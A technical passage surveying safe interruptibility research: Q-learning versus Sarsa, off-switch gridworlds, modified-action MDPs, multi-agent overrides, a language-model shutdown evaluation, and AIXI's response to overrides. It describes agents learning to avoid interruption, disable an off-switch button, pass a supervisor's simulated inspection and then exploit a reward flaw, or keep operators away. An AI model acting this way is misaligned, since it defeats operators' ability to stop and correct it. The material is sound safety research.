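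This argument need not apply to a policy that randomises. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, construct one that is strongly optimal in all computable environments, provided the agent doesn't become ever more far-sighted. Its probability of exploring tends to zero, but it never stops exploring altogether. An agent that explores with probability 1/t at step t behaves the same way.

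Lattimore and Hutter point out a weakness in both conditions. If a learner enters a "hell" state it cannot leave, the optimal policy can do no better from there, so the gap between them is zero and the learner counts as optimal.

### The definition

The definition of safe interruptibility also needs the extension value, because the policy being evaluated is no longer the one that produces the history. If one policy acts until step t and a second policy then takes over, the extension value is the second policy's expected discounted reward from that point on. The second policy is an asymptotically optimal extension of the first if the gap between its value and that of π* vanishes on the histories that the first policy produces. The gap can vanish in the strong or the weak sense.

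Orseau and Armstrong then define a base policy π as safely interruptible if, for every initiation function I and every interruption policy π^INT, there is a sequence θ_t that tends to 1 and makes π an asymptotically optimal extension of INT^θ(π). In the strong version, this means that

V(π*, h_t) − V(π, h_t) → 0,

where h_t is now a history that the interruptible policy INT^θ(π) has produced. The weak version requires only that the average of these gaps goes to zero.

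This criterion concerns what would happen if engineers permanently disconnected the override at step t. The base policy would then select every action, using what it learned while people were interrupting it. The difference between its expected reward and that of an agent that starts from the same situation but knows the environment fully must shrink to zero as t grows. The disconnection is hypothetical. In reality the override stays in place and becomes more reliable, because θ_t tends to 1.

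Designers may choose θ to suit the initiation function and the interruption policy, but the same θ must work in every environment of the class. The condition also has to hold for every interruption policy, including harmful ones. An interruption policy that drives a robot off a cliff doesn't violate the condition, because at the bottom of the cliff the base policy does as well as any other. Orseau and Armstrong don't discuss this case, but it follows from the weakness that Lattimore and Hutter describe. "Safely" refers to the effect of interruptions on learning, and designers have to make sure separately that the interruption policy is good.

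*The Veto Variable* (2026) describes the guarantee as asymptotic and specific to particular algorithms. A learner that needs a billion steps to remove the bias still satisfies the definition. The guarantee also concerns how interruptions affect what the agent learns. Eliezer Yudkowsky points out in *Interruptibility* that this is different from whether an agent that foresees being switched off would allow it.

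Some later work describes safe interruptibility more loosely. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a collection of small test environments, asks for agents that "neither seek nor avoid interruptions". The formal definition refers only to lost reward, not to seeking or avoiding interruptions. Leike and colleagues score agents by their reward in episodes without interruptions. They call this an imperfect approximation of the definition because it can fail if the agent knows in advance whether an interruption is coming.

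The definition also assumes that an optimal policy exists to compare the learner with, which becomes a problem when several agents learn at once. El Mhamdi and colleagues give an example with two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often takes over and brakes, but not when Bob's car is close behind, because he fears a collision. Braking slows both cars, so Bob's car learns to follow too closely, and Adam can no longer brake even when there is snow on the road. The best policy for each car depends on what the other has learned, and many multi-agent algorithms are not guaranteed to converge to optimal behaviour. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore put their condition on the learning process. The agents must keep exploring despite the interruptions. How they next update their estimates must also not depend on θ, given their current estimates, the situation and the actions.

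### Why the override must sometimes fail

The definition of safe interruption allows the agent to ignore the button, because an override that always works can prevent the learner from observing part of the environment. Suppose a robot stands at a junction where turning left always gives a reward of 0.6, while turning right gives 1 in one possible environment and 0 in another. After either turn, the robot returns to the junction. Someone presses the button at every step, and the interruption policy always turns left. If θ is 1, the robot turns left forever and never observes anything that distinguishes the two environments.

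The definition's test is how the base policy performs once the override is disconnected. If the policy turns left, it loses 0.4 on that step in the environment where turning right gives 1. If it turns right, it loses 0.6 in the other environment. A million more interrupted steps would not change this, and randomising between the two turns would only divide the loss between the environments. So no base policy can be safely interruptible for both environments with θ fixed at 1. Orseau and Armstrong state more generally that interrupting with certainty can prevent convergence to the optimal policy, and this example shows one way this can happen.

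Letting θ start below 1 gives the robot an occasional chance to turn right. How quickly θ may rise depends on how much exploration the learner needs. If someone presses the button at every step, θ_t = 1 − 1/t makes the override fail about 14 times on average in the first million steps, and the expected number of failures grows without limit. With θ_t = 1 − 1/t², the expected number of failures over all time is about 1.6. That might be enough if the robot can learn the reward for turning right from one try, but not if the reward is random and the robot has to turn right many times. The base policy also has to turn right some of the times the override fails, so a learner that rarely explores needs θ to rise more slowly.

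At the other extreme, if θ_t were always 0, the interruptible policy would be identical to the base policy. Any asymptotically optimal learner would then count as safely interruptible, even though pressing the button would never interrupt it. Requiring θ_t to tend to 1 rules this out, because the probability of an interruption then approaches the I(h) that the designers specified.

However, the requirement applies only in the limit. A button that does nothing for the first billion steps can satisfy it, as long as it becomes reliable afterwards. This is a problem in an emergency, because the override is least reliable early on, when the agent has learned little and is most likely to need interrupting. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether θ can rise faster than in their proofs without losing the guarantees.

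### An agent that already knows its environment

An agent with nothing to learn does not need to explore. Orseau and Armstrong prove (Theorem 7) that the optimal policy for a known environment is safely interruptible in the strong sense, for any initiation function, interruption policy and sequence θ.

To prove it, let the base policy be π* and let the interruptible policy INT^θ(π*) run until step t, producing the history h_t. Interruptions may have led to a history that π* would never produce alone, but π* is the best continuation after every possible history. The definition compares the value of π* after h_t with the value of the base policy after h_t. Since the base policy is π*, the gap is exactly zero at every step. This holds for any θ, so the designers may set θ to 1 from the start, which means the override never has to fail.

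AI-mu is therefore safely interruptible if it plans as though its own policy will select all its future actions. In the warehouse, an operator could send it back inside a hundred times, and it would still go out for the next box. The theorem covers a class that contains only this environment. For an agent that still has to discover its environment, the theorem shows only that the target policy is safely interruptible.

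### An agent that plans around interruptions

An agent that fully knows its environment can still fail to be safely interruptible if it also takes the overrides into account. The int-optimal policy is not, in general, safely interruptible even in the weak sense (Theorem 8). Orseau and Armstrong prove this using a two-state environment (s1 and s2) and a discount factor of 0.5. They omit the factor (1 − γ) from the value formula, so a reward of 1 at every step is worth 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2.

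The agent starts in state s1. There, action b gives a reward of 0.9 and keeps the agent in s1, while action a gives a reward of 1 and moves it to s2. In s2, action a again gives a reward of 1, but with probability θ an interruption forces the agent to take b, which gives a reward of 0. Interruptions occur only in s2.

Without interruptions, the best policy always takes a and has a value of 2. Always taking b in s1 has a value of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. With interruptions, an agent that takes a in s1 earns 1 immediately and then an expected reward of at most 1 − θ in s2. Even if it earned the maximum reward of 1 at every step after that, its value would be no more than

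1 + 0.5 × (1 − θ) + (0.25 + 0.125 + …) = 2 − 0.5θ.

For θ of at least 0.5, this is at most 1.75. Taking b first and moving to s2 later doesn't help, because the same limit applies from the moment the agent leaves. So the int-optimal policy always takes b in s1.

| Action always taken in s1 | Value without interruptions | Value when θ is at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| a (optimal policy) | 2 | at most 1.75 |
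| b (int-optimal policy) | 1.8 | 1.8 |

An agent following the int-optimal policy is always in s1, so its history never contains an interruption. Under the definition's test, if someone disconnects the override, the optimal policy is worth 2 from s1 and the int-optimal policy is worth 1.8. The gap is 0.2 at every step, so its average stays at 0.2 however long the agent runs. A different choice of θ doesn't help, because by the formula b is the better action whenever θ is above 0.4, and any sequence that tends to 1 eventually stays above that.

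The int-optimal agent fails in this way even though it knows its environment and the override perfectly. Sarsa, a standard learning algorithm, ends up with the same policy because it learns the value of the behaviour it actually follows. Langlois and Everitt call the underlying motive an adversarial state incentive, meaning that the agent steers towards states where having its actions modified reduces its reward less. To an operator who looked only at the record, the agent would appear never to have needed an interruption.

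If the base policy is instead the optimal policy, the safely interruptible agent loses value by going back to s2 while interruptions continue. As θ approaches 1, the limit of 2 − 0.5θ falls to 1.5, while the int-optimal policy still earns 1.8, so the loss is at least 0.3.

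## Which standard learning algorithms are safely interruptible?

The optimal policy for a known environment is safely interruptible, so designers could let a robot learn its task undisturbed and add the override afterwards. Orseau and Armstrong mention this approach, but it doesn't help with a robot that keeps learning while people supervise it. For that case, they studied two standard algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa. The two algorithms' update rules differ in one term, which determines whether interruptions bias what the algorithm learns.

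### Two update rules

Both algorithms work in a Markov decision process, an environment in which the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. Each keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for every state s and action a, which estimates the total discounted reward that follows from taking a in s. The agent usually takes the action with the highest entry, but with a small probability ε it picks an action at random in order to explore. When it has taken action a in state s, received reward r and arrived in state s′, it moves the entry part of the way towards a target:

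Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) × Q(s, a) + α × target.

The learning rate α sets how far the entry moves. The targets are

Q-learning: r + γ × (the highest entry for s′)

Sarsa: r + γ × Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent takes next.

Sarsa is on-policy because its target uses the value of the action the agent takes next. Q-learning is off-policy because its target uses the value of the best next action in the table, whether or not the agent takes it.

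A simplified warehouse example illustrates the effect of an override. The robot receives a reward of 0.6 per step for sorting boxes inside, 1 per step for carrying boxes outside, and 0 for walking through the door in either direction. The discount factor γ is 0.9, and values are discounted sums of rewards, without the factor (1 − γ). The robot has already learned the correct values for the uninterrupted task.

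| State | Action | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Inside | go out | 9 |
| Inside | sort boxes | 8.7 |
| Outside | carry boxes | 10 |
| Outside | go in | 8.1 |

The robot goes out, it starts to rain, and the override makes the robot go back in. Q-learning's target for "go out" is 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the entry stays at 9. Sarsa's target is 0.9 × 8.1 = 7.29, because the robot's next action was to go in. With a learning rate of 0.1, the entry falls to about 8.83. If the robot goes straight out again and the override brings it back again, the entry falls to about 8.67, which is below the 8.7 for sorting, so the Sarsa robot now prefers to stay inside.

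If the override takes effect on half of all outdoor steps, Sarsa's estimates settle at 6 for sorting and about 5.24 for going out, while Q-learning's remain at 8.7 and 9.

Q-learning must also update on the forced step itself, crediting the reward of 0 to "go in", the action the robot executed. If the program credited it to "carry boxes", the action the robot's own policy proposed, the entry for "carry boxes" would fall from 10 to 9.81, and the robot would again learn as if the interruptions were part of the task.

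### What the proofs assume

The proofs for these algorithms need more assumptions than the definition of safe interruptibility does. The environment must have finitely many states and actions, the agent must be able to get from any state to any other, and rewards must be bounded. For every state and action, the learning rates must add up to infinity over time while their squares add up to a finite number. The first condition lets the learner correct any initial error, and the second makes random fluctuations die out. A learning rate of 1/n at the nth update satisfies both conditions, but a constant rate of 0.1 fails the second.

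The agent must be able to get from any state to any other, so the environment can't contain traps. It can't contain a permanent shutdown either, since a robot that is off for good never returns to work. The theorems about Q-learning and Sarsa therefore cover only interruptions that end, though Orseau and Armstrong don't state this explicitly.

The agent must also try every action in every state infinitely often, even while the override keeps taking control, and ε must tend to 0 so that the base policy ends up choosing the best action in its table. Orseau and Armstrong give two schedules that achieve this. One depends on n, the number of visits to the current state:

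ε = c/√n and θ = 1 − c′/√n,

where c and c′ are constants above 0 and no greater than 1, and θ is the probability that the override takes effect once someone has pressed the button. In the worst case, someone presses the button at every visit. The agent then explores only if the override fails and the random draw for exploration comes up as well. With m actions to choose from, it tries any particular one with a probability of at least cc′/(mn). The sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … grows without limit, and a standard result in probability theory, the Borel–Cantelli lemma, then guarantees infinitely many tries.

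The tries come slowly, though. With two actions and both constants equal to 1, this lower bound adds up to only about seven tries in the first million visits. If ε and the override's failure rate both fell as 1/n, the corresponding sum over all visits would be about 0.8, and the agent might never explore the action.

The other schedule depends on the time step t, with ε = c/log t and θ = 1 − c′/log t. To reach a distant state, the agent may need several exploratory steps in a row without an override, and the probability of this is a power of 1/log t. Any such power eventually stays above 1/t, so the sum again grows without limit. With c′ = 1, the override still fails 7% of the time at step one million and 5% at step one billion. El Mhamdi and colleagues point out that these rates guard against an operator who tries to interrupt at every step, and that θ could rise faster in ordinary use.

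### Why Q-learning passes and Sarsa fails

Under these assumptions, Q-learning is safely interruptible in the strong sense (Theorem 14). The proof uses the average target for each entry, which in Q-learning is the expected reward plus γ times the expected highest entry in the next state. The reward and the next state depend only on s and a, and the highest entry depends only on the table, so the average target is the same whether the agent or the override chose the action. Interruptions therefore change how often the agent updates an entry, but not the value the entry moves towards.

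Updating also shrinks the errors in the table. If every entry is within 1 of its correct value, every average target is within γ of its correct value, because errors enter the target only through the next state's entries, which the rule multiplies by γ. With enough exploration and suitable learning rates, the table therefore converges to the correct values for the uninterrupted task. The base policy becomes greedy with respect to that table, so its actions become optimal, as the definition requires.

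Sarsa's average target contains the override. For a next state s′, where I(s′) is high if the agent should give up control, the rule averages the entries as follows:

θ × I(s′) × (average entry under the interruption policy) + (1 − θ × I(s′)) × (highest entry).

A further term for exploration vanishes over time. Orseau and Armstrong prove that errors shrink here too, so Sarsa converges to the values of the interrupted behaviour. In their two-state environment, Sarsa's base policy becomes the int-optimal policy, so Sarsa isn't safely interruptible even in the weak sense (Theorem 15). More data doesn't remove the bias, because it is in the values Sarsa converges to.

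Orseau and Armstrong repair Sarsa with a variant called Safe Sarsa. In state s′, it draws an extra action a′ from the base policy and uses that action's table entry in the target, without executing the action. When the override sends the warehouse robot inside, the extra draw is still nearly always "carry boxes", so the target for going out is usually 9. The average target no longer contains θ, and as exploration fades the table converges to the same values as Q-learning's. With enough exploration, Safe Sarsa is therefore safely interruptible in the strong sense (Theorem 17).

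### Tests in a gridworld and with a cart and pole

In 2017, Leike and colleagues tested the prediction on agents that used small neural networks instead of tables. In their off-switch environment, an agent moves through a grid, earning a reward of 50 for reaching a goal and losing 1 per step, for at most 100 steps per episode. The only route to the goal passes through a corridor with an interruption cell. Half the time, an interruption holds the agent there until the episode ends. The agent can prevent this by first detouring to a button that disables the mechanism. An interrupted episode gives a total reward of about −100, so an agent that maximises reward presses the button, while a safely interruptible agent heads straight for the corridor.

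Leike and colleagues trained two algorithms for a million steps, with 20 random seeds each, and left out the worst quarter of the runs. A2C, which learns on-policy, learned to press the button, but Rainbow, an extension of Q-learning, did not.

This agrees with the theory, but Rainbow's result depended on two implementation details. First, when the override replaced the agent's move to the left with a move up, Rainbow had to update its estimate for "up", the move the agent had executed. Leike and colleagues had to change their code to make it do so. Second, they switched off n-step returns, a feature of Rainbow that adds up the rewards from several real steps before it consults the network's estimates. Some of those steps may be forced, so the target becomes partly on-policy. In another of their environments, using three-step returns was enough to change which behaviour Rainbow learned. A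 team using a standard implementation of Q-learning therefore can't assume that the theorem applies.

An amateur experiment from the same year shows that the effect can be hard to measure. Möhn, in *(Non-)Interruptibility of Sarsa(λ) and Q-Learning*, used the cart-pole task, in which an algorithm pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. An interruption with a reward of 0 occurred whenever the cart moved more than 1.0 units to the right of the centre. Möhn ran 156 rounds of 200 episodes for each combination of algorithm and environment, and counted the steps the cart spent within 1.0 units of the centre on each side. At first the interruptions seemed to push the cart's behaviour to the left under both algorithms. With interruptions, the cart spent four to six times as many steps on the left under Sarsa(λ) as it did without them, and two to three times as many under Q-learning.

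Möhn later marked the report as outdated because corrected data were much less clear. In one run, Sarsa spent 6.7 times as many steps on the left as on the right without interruptions, and 7.2 times as many with interruptions. For Q-learning, the ratio rose from 0.9 to 3.0. In some other runs, the interrupted learner spent relatively more time on the right, where the interruptions happened.

Stuart Armstrong found a flaw in the original count, which Möhn explained in a forum comment under the name rmoehn. An uninterrupted cart could roll past the 1.0 mark, where its steps didn't count, and then return and add more steps on the right. An interrupted cart couldn't do this, so even a perfectly interruptible learner could appear to avoid the mark. In a revised report, Möhn no longer draws the original conclusion. The theorems also don't predict a particular result here, because they concern the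 long-run behaviour of learners that store their values in tables, while Möhn's learners approximated their values with smooth functions, always explored 10% of the time and started afresh after every 200 episodes.

### Policy search and other changes to actions

Orseau and Armstrong left open whether every learning algorithm has a simple repair like Safe Sarsa. They gave policy search as an example, which adjusts a policy directly instead of deriving it from a table of values. Leike and colleagues later listed policy-gradient methods, a form of policy search, among the algorithms that aren't safely interruptible, although the 2016 proof of failure covers only Sarsa.

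Langlois and Everitt (2021) analysed the problem in a more general model, a Markov decision process with one added rule. The rule takes the agent's policy and the current state and gives the probability that the agent executes each action. It can represent an override or damage to a robot's motor.

Black-box policy search, such as evolution strategies, tries out policies and keeps those that collect the most reward. It ignores which action led to which state, so it finds the best policy for the environment with the modifications included. When the modifications are overrides, this policy is int-optimal by the 2016 definition, and int-optimal policies aren't always safely interruptible.

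Q-learning converges to the values of the unmodified environment under any of these rules, provided that the agent still tries every action in every state infinitely often. Safe Sarsa, which Langlois and Everitt call Virtual Sarsa, does the same. How an algorithm responds to overrides depends on whether its update target contains the modified actions. Whether it learns on-policy or off-policy doesn't reliably predict this, since Safe Sarsa is on-policy in the sense that it values its own current policy.

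Ordinary Sarsa accounts for modifications at later steps but scores the current action as if the agent will certainly execute it. If the rule that modifies actions depends on the policy, Sarsa may have nothing to converge to. In one of Langlois and Everitt's examples, an agent can stop with a reward of 2, stop with a reward of −2, or collect 1 and continue. If its policy is certain to continue, the rule forces it to take the −2 instead. With a discount factor of 0.9, continuing is worth more than 2 as long as the policy leaves some chance of stopping, so a greedy agent should continue with certainty. Once it does, continuing is worth only 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8 and the agent should take the 2, so no policy is consistent with its own values.

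They also tested the algorithms on a supervision task. The agent chooses between doing a job in simulation and doing it in reality, and 10% of the time it gets the one it didn't choose. In either place it can do the job properly or exploit a flaw in the reward. Doing the job properly earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting the flaw earns 1 more in each case. Before a real job, a supervisor runs the agent's policy in simulation. If the simulated agent exploits the flaw, the supervisor aborts the real job and the agent receives −3. Each algorithm learned the same policy in all 100 of its training runs. The average rewards below follow from the rules of the task.

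| Algorithm | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | reality | exploits the flaw | tries to exploit it | −2.6 |
| Sarsa | simulation | exploits the flaw | tries to exploit it | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | reality | does the job properly | exploits the flaw | 2.7 |

Sarsa avoids the place where the supervisor intervenes. Evolution strategies find a policy that passes the inspection and then exploits the flaw in the reward. Langlois and Everitt argue that the agents with the lowest reward are preferable, because their behaviour shows the supervisor that the reward is flawed.

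On a slightly altered off-switch grid, the final policies of Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the button alone, while those of Sarsa and evolution strategies pressed it. Some runs of Virtual Sarsa alternated between the two behaviours during training. Langlois and Everitt attribute this to the fixed learning rate they used on this grid, which violates one of the theorem's assumptions. They used a fixed rate because a rate of 1/n made learning extremely slow. The conditions that guarantee convergence may therefore be impractical even on a small grid.

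Ignoring overrides can also harm the agent. In a second grid from Leike and colleagues, the agent can earn an extra 5 by drinking whisky on its way to a reward of 50, but afterwards 90% of its actions are random. In Langlois and Everitt's smaller version, Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa drank the whisky because they valued the rest of the journey as if they would still control every step. Sarsa and evolution strategies walked around it. Designers can make Q-learning avoid the whisky by crediting each outcome to the action the agent proposed, which makes the random steps part of the environment, but the same choice would spoil its response to an off switch. Designers therefore have to decide, for each thing that might change the agent's actions, whether the agent should learn from that change.

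The analysis covers policy search only for black-box methods. Langlois and Everitt also tried REINFORCE, a policy-gradient method that Orseau and Armstrong had cited, on a task with three actions worth 1, 0 and −1. The environment mostly executed actions that the policy gave low probability. Evolution strategies learned to favour the worst action and earned an average reward of 0.55, while Q-learning and both forms of Sarsa always chose the best action and earned −0.46. REINFORCE chose the two better actions almost equally often and earned −0.54. Langlois and Everitt left a precise account of its behaviour to future work.

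### Several learners

When several agents learn together, overriding one can bias the others, as with the car that learned to follow too closely. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore require that the agents keep exploring and that their updates don't depend on θ, instead of requiring optimal behaviour. They call a learning rule neutral if neither the rule nor the data it uses depends on θ, given the current estimates, the state and the actions of all the agents. Q-learning and Safe Sarsa are neutral, but ordinary Sarsa isn't.

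A neutral rule is enough if every agent can see what all the others do and keeps a table entry for each combination of actions (Theorem 2). The reward and the next state depend only on the current state and that combination, so it doesn't matter which of the actions were forced. But the table can get very large. With ten agents and four actions each, every agent needs more than a million entries per state.

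Agents that record only their own actions need only four entries per state, but a neutral rule isn't enough for them (Theorem 3). El Mhamdi and colleagues prove this with a game in which two agents each pick 0 or 1 and both earn 1 if their picks match. The override pushes agent A towards 0 and agent B towards 1 at every step. Suppose B's table currently favours 1 and B explores at random 20% of the time. Without overrides, B picks 0 with probability 0.1, so A has a 0.1 chance of earning 1 when it picks 0. If the override takes effect 90% of the time, that chance falls to 0.01. A observes only its own pick and the reward, so it lowers its estimate of the value of picking 0.

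El Mhamdi and colleagues' remedy is to tell every agent, at each step, whether the override has acted on any of them, and to discard the steps where it has (Theorem 4). Deleting only single steps avoids the bias that comes from deleting whole interrupted episodes, because whether the override acts at a given step depends on the situation before that step, not on its result. An earlier step that led into danger stays in the data unless the override acted then too. The remaining steps show each agent how the others behave when nobody overrides them.

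This guarantee covers each update, but not the behaviour the agents finally settle on. If several stable outcomes are possible, interruptions can still steer the agents towards one by making some states more common than others. El Mhamdi and colleagues also warn that a neural network may overfit the states that interruptions push the agents into, and leave that case to later work.

### Language-model agents

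Recent shutdown evaluations of language models test whether trained models comply with requests to stop, which they are able to refuse. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted such requests into recorded software tasks and gave seven models a way to check that a request came from their operator. The models nearly always complied, with overall non-compliance rates of 0.8% to 3.6% across three sets of tasks, although one model reached 11.7% on one set. Most rates were higher when the models had no way to check the request. The evaluation doesn't override the models' actions or train them on the result, so it provides no evidence about what a learner would pick up from repeated interruptions.

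## What does AIXI learn when its actions are overridden?

Sarsa learns to avoid interruptions and Q-learning doesn't, because only Sarsa's update target contains the forced actions. AIXI instead learns by reweighting its candidate environments based on its history. Its response to an override therefore depends on how the override is recorded in that history, which AIXI's definition doesn't specify.

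### Actions are inputs

Each of AIXI's candidate environments takes the agent's action as given and predicts only the percept that follows. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, point out that these environments are not joint probability distributions over actions and percepts. An environment's posterior weight therefore depends only on its prior weight and on how well it predicted the percepts, so an action by itself is never evidence for or against an environment.

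AIXI's planning treats actions in a similar way. To value an action, AIXI averages over the possible next percepts, assumes it will then take the best action, averages over the percepts after that, and so on. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) describe this as the assumption that nothing in the environment can overwrite the agent's policy. They compare AIXI to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but isn't inside the game.

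In AIXI's definition, the action AIXI chooses is also the action recorded in its history. An override makes the two differ, so the designers have to decide which one to record. The analysis of the two options below is derived from the definitions, not taken from a source.

Consider a version of the warehouse in which sorting boxes gives a reward of 0.4 per step. Fetching a box takes two steps: going out, for a reward of 0, and carrying the box in, for a reward of 1. Without overrides, fetching averages 0.5 per step and is the better job. It rains on half the trips, the robot can't see the weather from inside, and in the rain an override always makes it come back in empty-handed, for a reward of 0. Fetching then averages only 0.25 per step. (With a discount factor of 0.99, the values are very close to these averages.)

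### Recording the executed action

In Orseau and Armstrong's scheme the history contains the executed action, so a forced return appears as "go in" with a reward of 0. Environments that agree about the reward for coming back empty-handed keep their relative weights. On dry days the history shows "carry" with a reward of 1, which supports environments in which carrying always pays. AIXI therefore continues to value fetching at about 0.5 per step, and it goes out again however often the override has brought it back. (It has never carried a box in the rain, so its estimate for rainy days relies on the dry ones and on the prior's preference for simple rules.)

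It also has no reason to disable the button. That would take a step, and by AIXI's calculation nothing would be better afterwards.

AIXI's predictions remain reliable along the actual history, whether AIXI, an operator or a random process selects the actions. Suppose the true environment is deterministic and has a prior weight of 2^−20. For any sequence of actions, AIXI's mixture over environments assigns a joint probability of at least 2^−20 to the resulting percepts, because the true environment alone contributes that much. Each time AIXI gives the actual next percept a probability of ½ or less, the joint probability falls by at least half, so this can happen at most 20 times.

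But AIXI can't learn that the override will make it "go in" again, because its candidate environments don't predict actions. The history does contain evidence of the overrides. AIXI's policy is a fixed function of the history, so one could calculate that AIXI would have carried the box on all those rainy days and compare that with the recorded actions. Bayesian updating over environments doesn't use that comparison. AIXI therefore keeps expecting 0.5 per step from fetching and keeps getting 0.25, when it could get 0.4 by sorting.

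Orseau and Armstrong imagine an agent that is stopped for an hour every night at 2 a.m. They want it to arrange its work so that the break does little harm, but not to resist the break. If the history records executed actions, AIXI can't prepare for the break, because its plan for 2 a.m. contains whichever action it values most. This is a drawback if the operators announce their interruptions, and Orseau and Armstrong think scheduled interruptions may need a completely different solution.

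### Recording the intended action

Now suppose the history records the action AIXI chose. On a rainy day it shows "carry" with a reward of 0. AIXI is then interacting with a new environment that consists of the old one and the override. For a given history h and intended action a, the new environment predicts percept e with probability

θ I(h) × Σ_b π^INT(b | h) μ(e | h, b) + (1 − θ I(h)) × μ(e | h, a).

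Here b ranges over the actions the interruption policy might take. The exact rule must also track past executed actions, which the history no longer shows. If the original environment and the interruption scheme are computable, so is their combination, and AIXI's universal prior gives it positive weight.

AIXI can learn about the override quickly. Suppose the shortest program for the combined environment is 20 bits longer than a program that rewards carrying half the time at random. The combined environment then starts with about a millionth of the random program's weight. Its relative weight doubles with each trip, because it predicts every reward correctly from the weather, while the random program gives each outcome a probability of ½. The two weights are equal after 20 trips, and after 30 the odds are about 1,000 to 1 in favour of the combined environment.

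Long before that, AIXI has a reason to stay inside, since fetching is worth 0.25 per step under both programs. AIXI can also use the more accurate program to work out what to change. If AIXI can try to disable the button in one step and immediately find out whether this worked, the attempt is worthwhile whenever its chance of success is above about 4%. To the extent that AIXI has learned the combined environment, it follows the int-optimal policy, which in general is not safely interruptible. Q-learning has the same problem if its designers credit each outcome to the action the agent proposed.

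When its history records the actions it intended, AIXI can also prepare for the 2 a.m. break, because it can learn a scheduled override like any other regularity in its environment. But knowing about the break also gives it a reason to prevent the break if doing so loses little reward.

### Learning from what happens around an interruption

The history contains AIXI's observations, whichever action it records. From these, AIXI can learn that rain brings a person out of the office and that this person walks towards the button. If the history records executed actions, this knowledge doesn't by itself lower the value of going outside, because AIXI plans to carry the box whether or not somebody is near the button.

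Interruptions lower the value AIXI assigns to fetching if the operator's arrival reduces the reward it can earn. Suppose that on rainy days the operator also blocks the door for two steps to inspect the robot, which can earn no reward during that time. AIXI expects to collect 1 on every trip, but a trip now takes two steps in dry weather and four in the rain, three on average. AIXI therefore estimates that fetching is worth about 0.33 per step, less than sorting. It stays inside, and it would gain from an action that kept the operator away, such as locking the office door. Recording the executed action removes only the effect of the forced actions on AIXI's estimates. In this example, a remote signal that took none of the robot's time would avoid the rest of the problem.

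### Agents that predict their own actions

AIXI treats actions as inputs, but a remark in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* suggests treating them instead as random variables drawn from a universal distribution and then conditioning on them. Several later designs predict actions as well as percepts, which changes how they respond to overrides.

*Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) defines an agent called Self-AIXI. It uses AIXI's mixture of environments and adds a mixture of candidate policies, ζ, to model its own behaviour. A candidate policy gains weight when it predicts the actions in the history well. Self-AIXI calculates the value of taking each available action now and then behaving as ζ predicts, and it takes the action with the highest value. The game-playing program MuZero similarly trains a policy to predict the results of its own search. In the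 paper's experiments, an approximation of Self-AIXI did better than an approximation of AIXI in three environments and equally well in the other two.

"Self-Predictive Universal AI" doesn't discuss overrides, but its definition of Self-AIXI implies that the agent can learn to expect them. If the history records executed actions, it shows the robot going in whenever it rains, so ζ predicts that the robot will do so again. Self-AIXI then values going outside as if it will bring back a box only half the time. In the warehouse, it prefers sorting once ζ gives carrying a probability below about 0.8.

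| Agent | Action recorded when the override acts | Estimated reward per step from fetching | Job chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | executed ("go in") | 0.5 | fetching |
| AIXI | intended ("carry") | 0.25 | sorting |
| Self-AIXI | executed ("go in") | 0.25 | sorting |

Self-AIXI therefore responds to overrides as Sarsa does, because both learn the value of the recorded behaviour. Recording the executed actions prevents AIXI from learning about the override but causes Self-AIXI to learn about it.

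This does not contradict Catt and colleagues' proof that Self-AIXI's performance approaches AIXI's, because their theorem assumes that Self-AIXI's own choices generate the history, and an override breaks that assumption. The theorem also requires that the class of candidate policies contain Self-AIXI's own policy, and it needs a further condition that Catt and colleagues conjecture is plausible. Kim and Lee call the assumptions unjustified and propose adding random exploration instead.

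A self-model is guaranteed to learn a policy only if that policy is among its candidates. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) uses a reflective oracle to construct a suitable class of policies for Self-AIXI. A reflective oracle is an idealised device that answers questions about programs, including those that consult it, so an agent that uses it can have hypotheses about agents like itself. If the interruption scheme is computable, adding it to a policy in this class should give another policy in the class. Self-AIXI could then learn its overridden behaviour too.

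Because Self-AIXI has separate policy and environment mixtures, designers might be able to repair this by updating the policy mixture on intended actions and the environment mixture on executed ones. The self-model would then predict what Self-AIXI would choose, and the override would not lower its value estimates. This resembles Safe Sarsa, but Catt and colleagues' proofs don't cover it.

The repair is harder for the agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. They use a single mixture over whole universes, each of which predicts both the agent's actions and its percepts. If the mixture gives positive weight to the true universe, its predictions of both converge to the truth. The theorem holds for any policy that generates the actions, including an overridden one, so these agents would learn to predict their own interruptions.

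Whether they act on that prediction depends on how they plan. One version plans one step ahead and then relies on its self-model, so it values going outside much as Self-AIXI does. Another version, the embedded Bayes-optimal agent, uses only the part of the mixture that predicts percepts and computes the best policy for that part. It can predict that it will go inside when it rains and still plan to carry the box.

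The Bayes-optimal agent may still learn to avoid the rain, because its own actions are evidence about which universe it is in. Suppose it gives equal weight to two universes. When it rains, the robot goes in with probability 0.9 in the first, where an operator is on duty, and 0.1 in the second, where there is no operator. After one forced return, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1, even if both universes predicted the same percepts. In AIXI's mixture, the corresponding environments would keep equal weights. If the first universe also includes long inspections at the door, the forced return lowers the agent's expected value of going outside.

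Wyeth and Hutter found another drawback of predicting actions. They study joint AIXI, which uses one universal distribution for the whole sequence of actions and percepts, in a very simple environment where each percept repeats the agent's last action. On some action sequences, joint AIXI never becomes permanently confident of this rule. AIXI does learn it, because the bound on its errors holds for every action sequence. Rescaling joint AIXI's predictions to sum to one restores learning in deterministic environments. The harmful sequences are uncomputable, and an operator with a button is unlikely to produce one. But joint AIXI has no general guarantee of learning when somebody else chooses its actions, as happens during an override.

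### Why AIXI fails the definition

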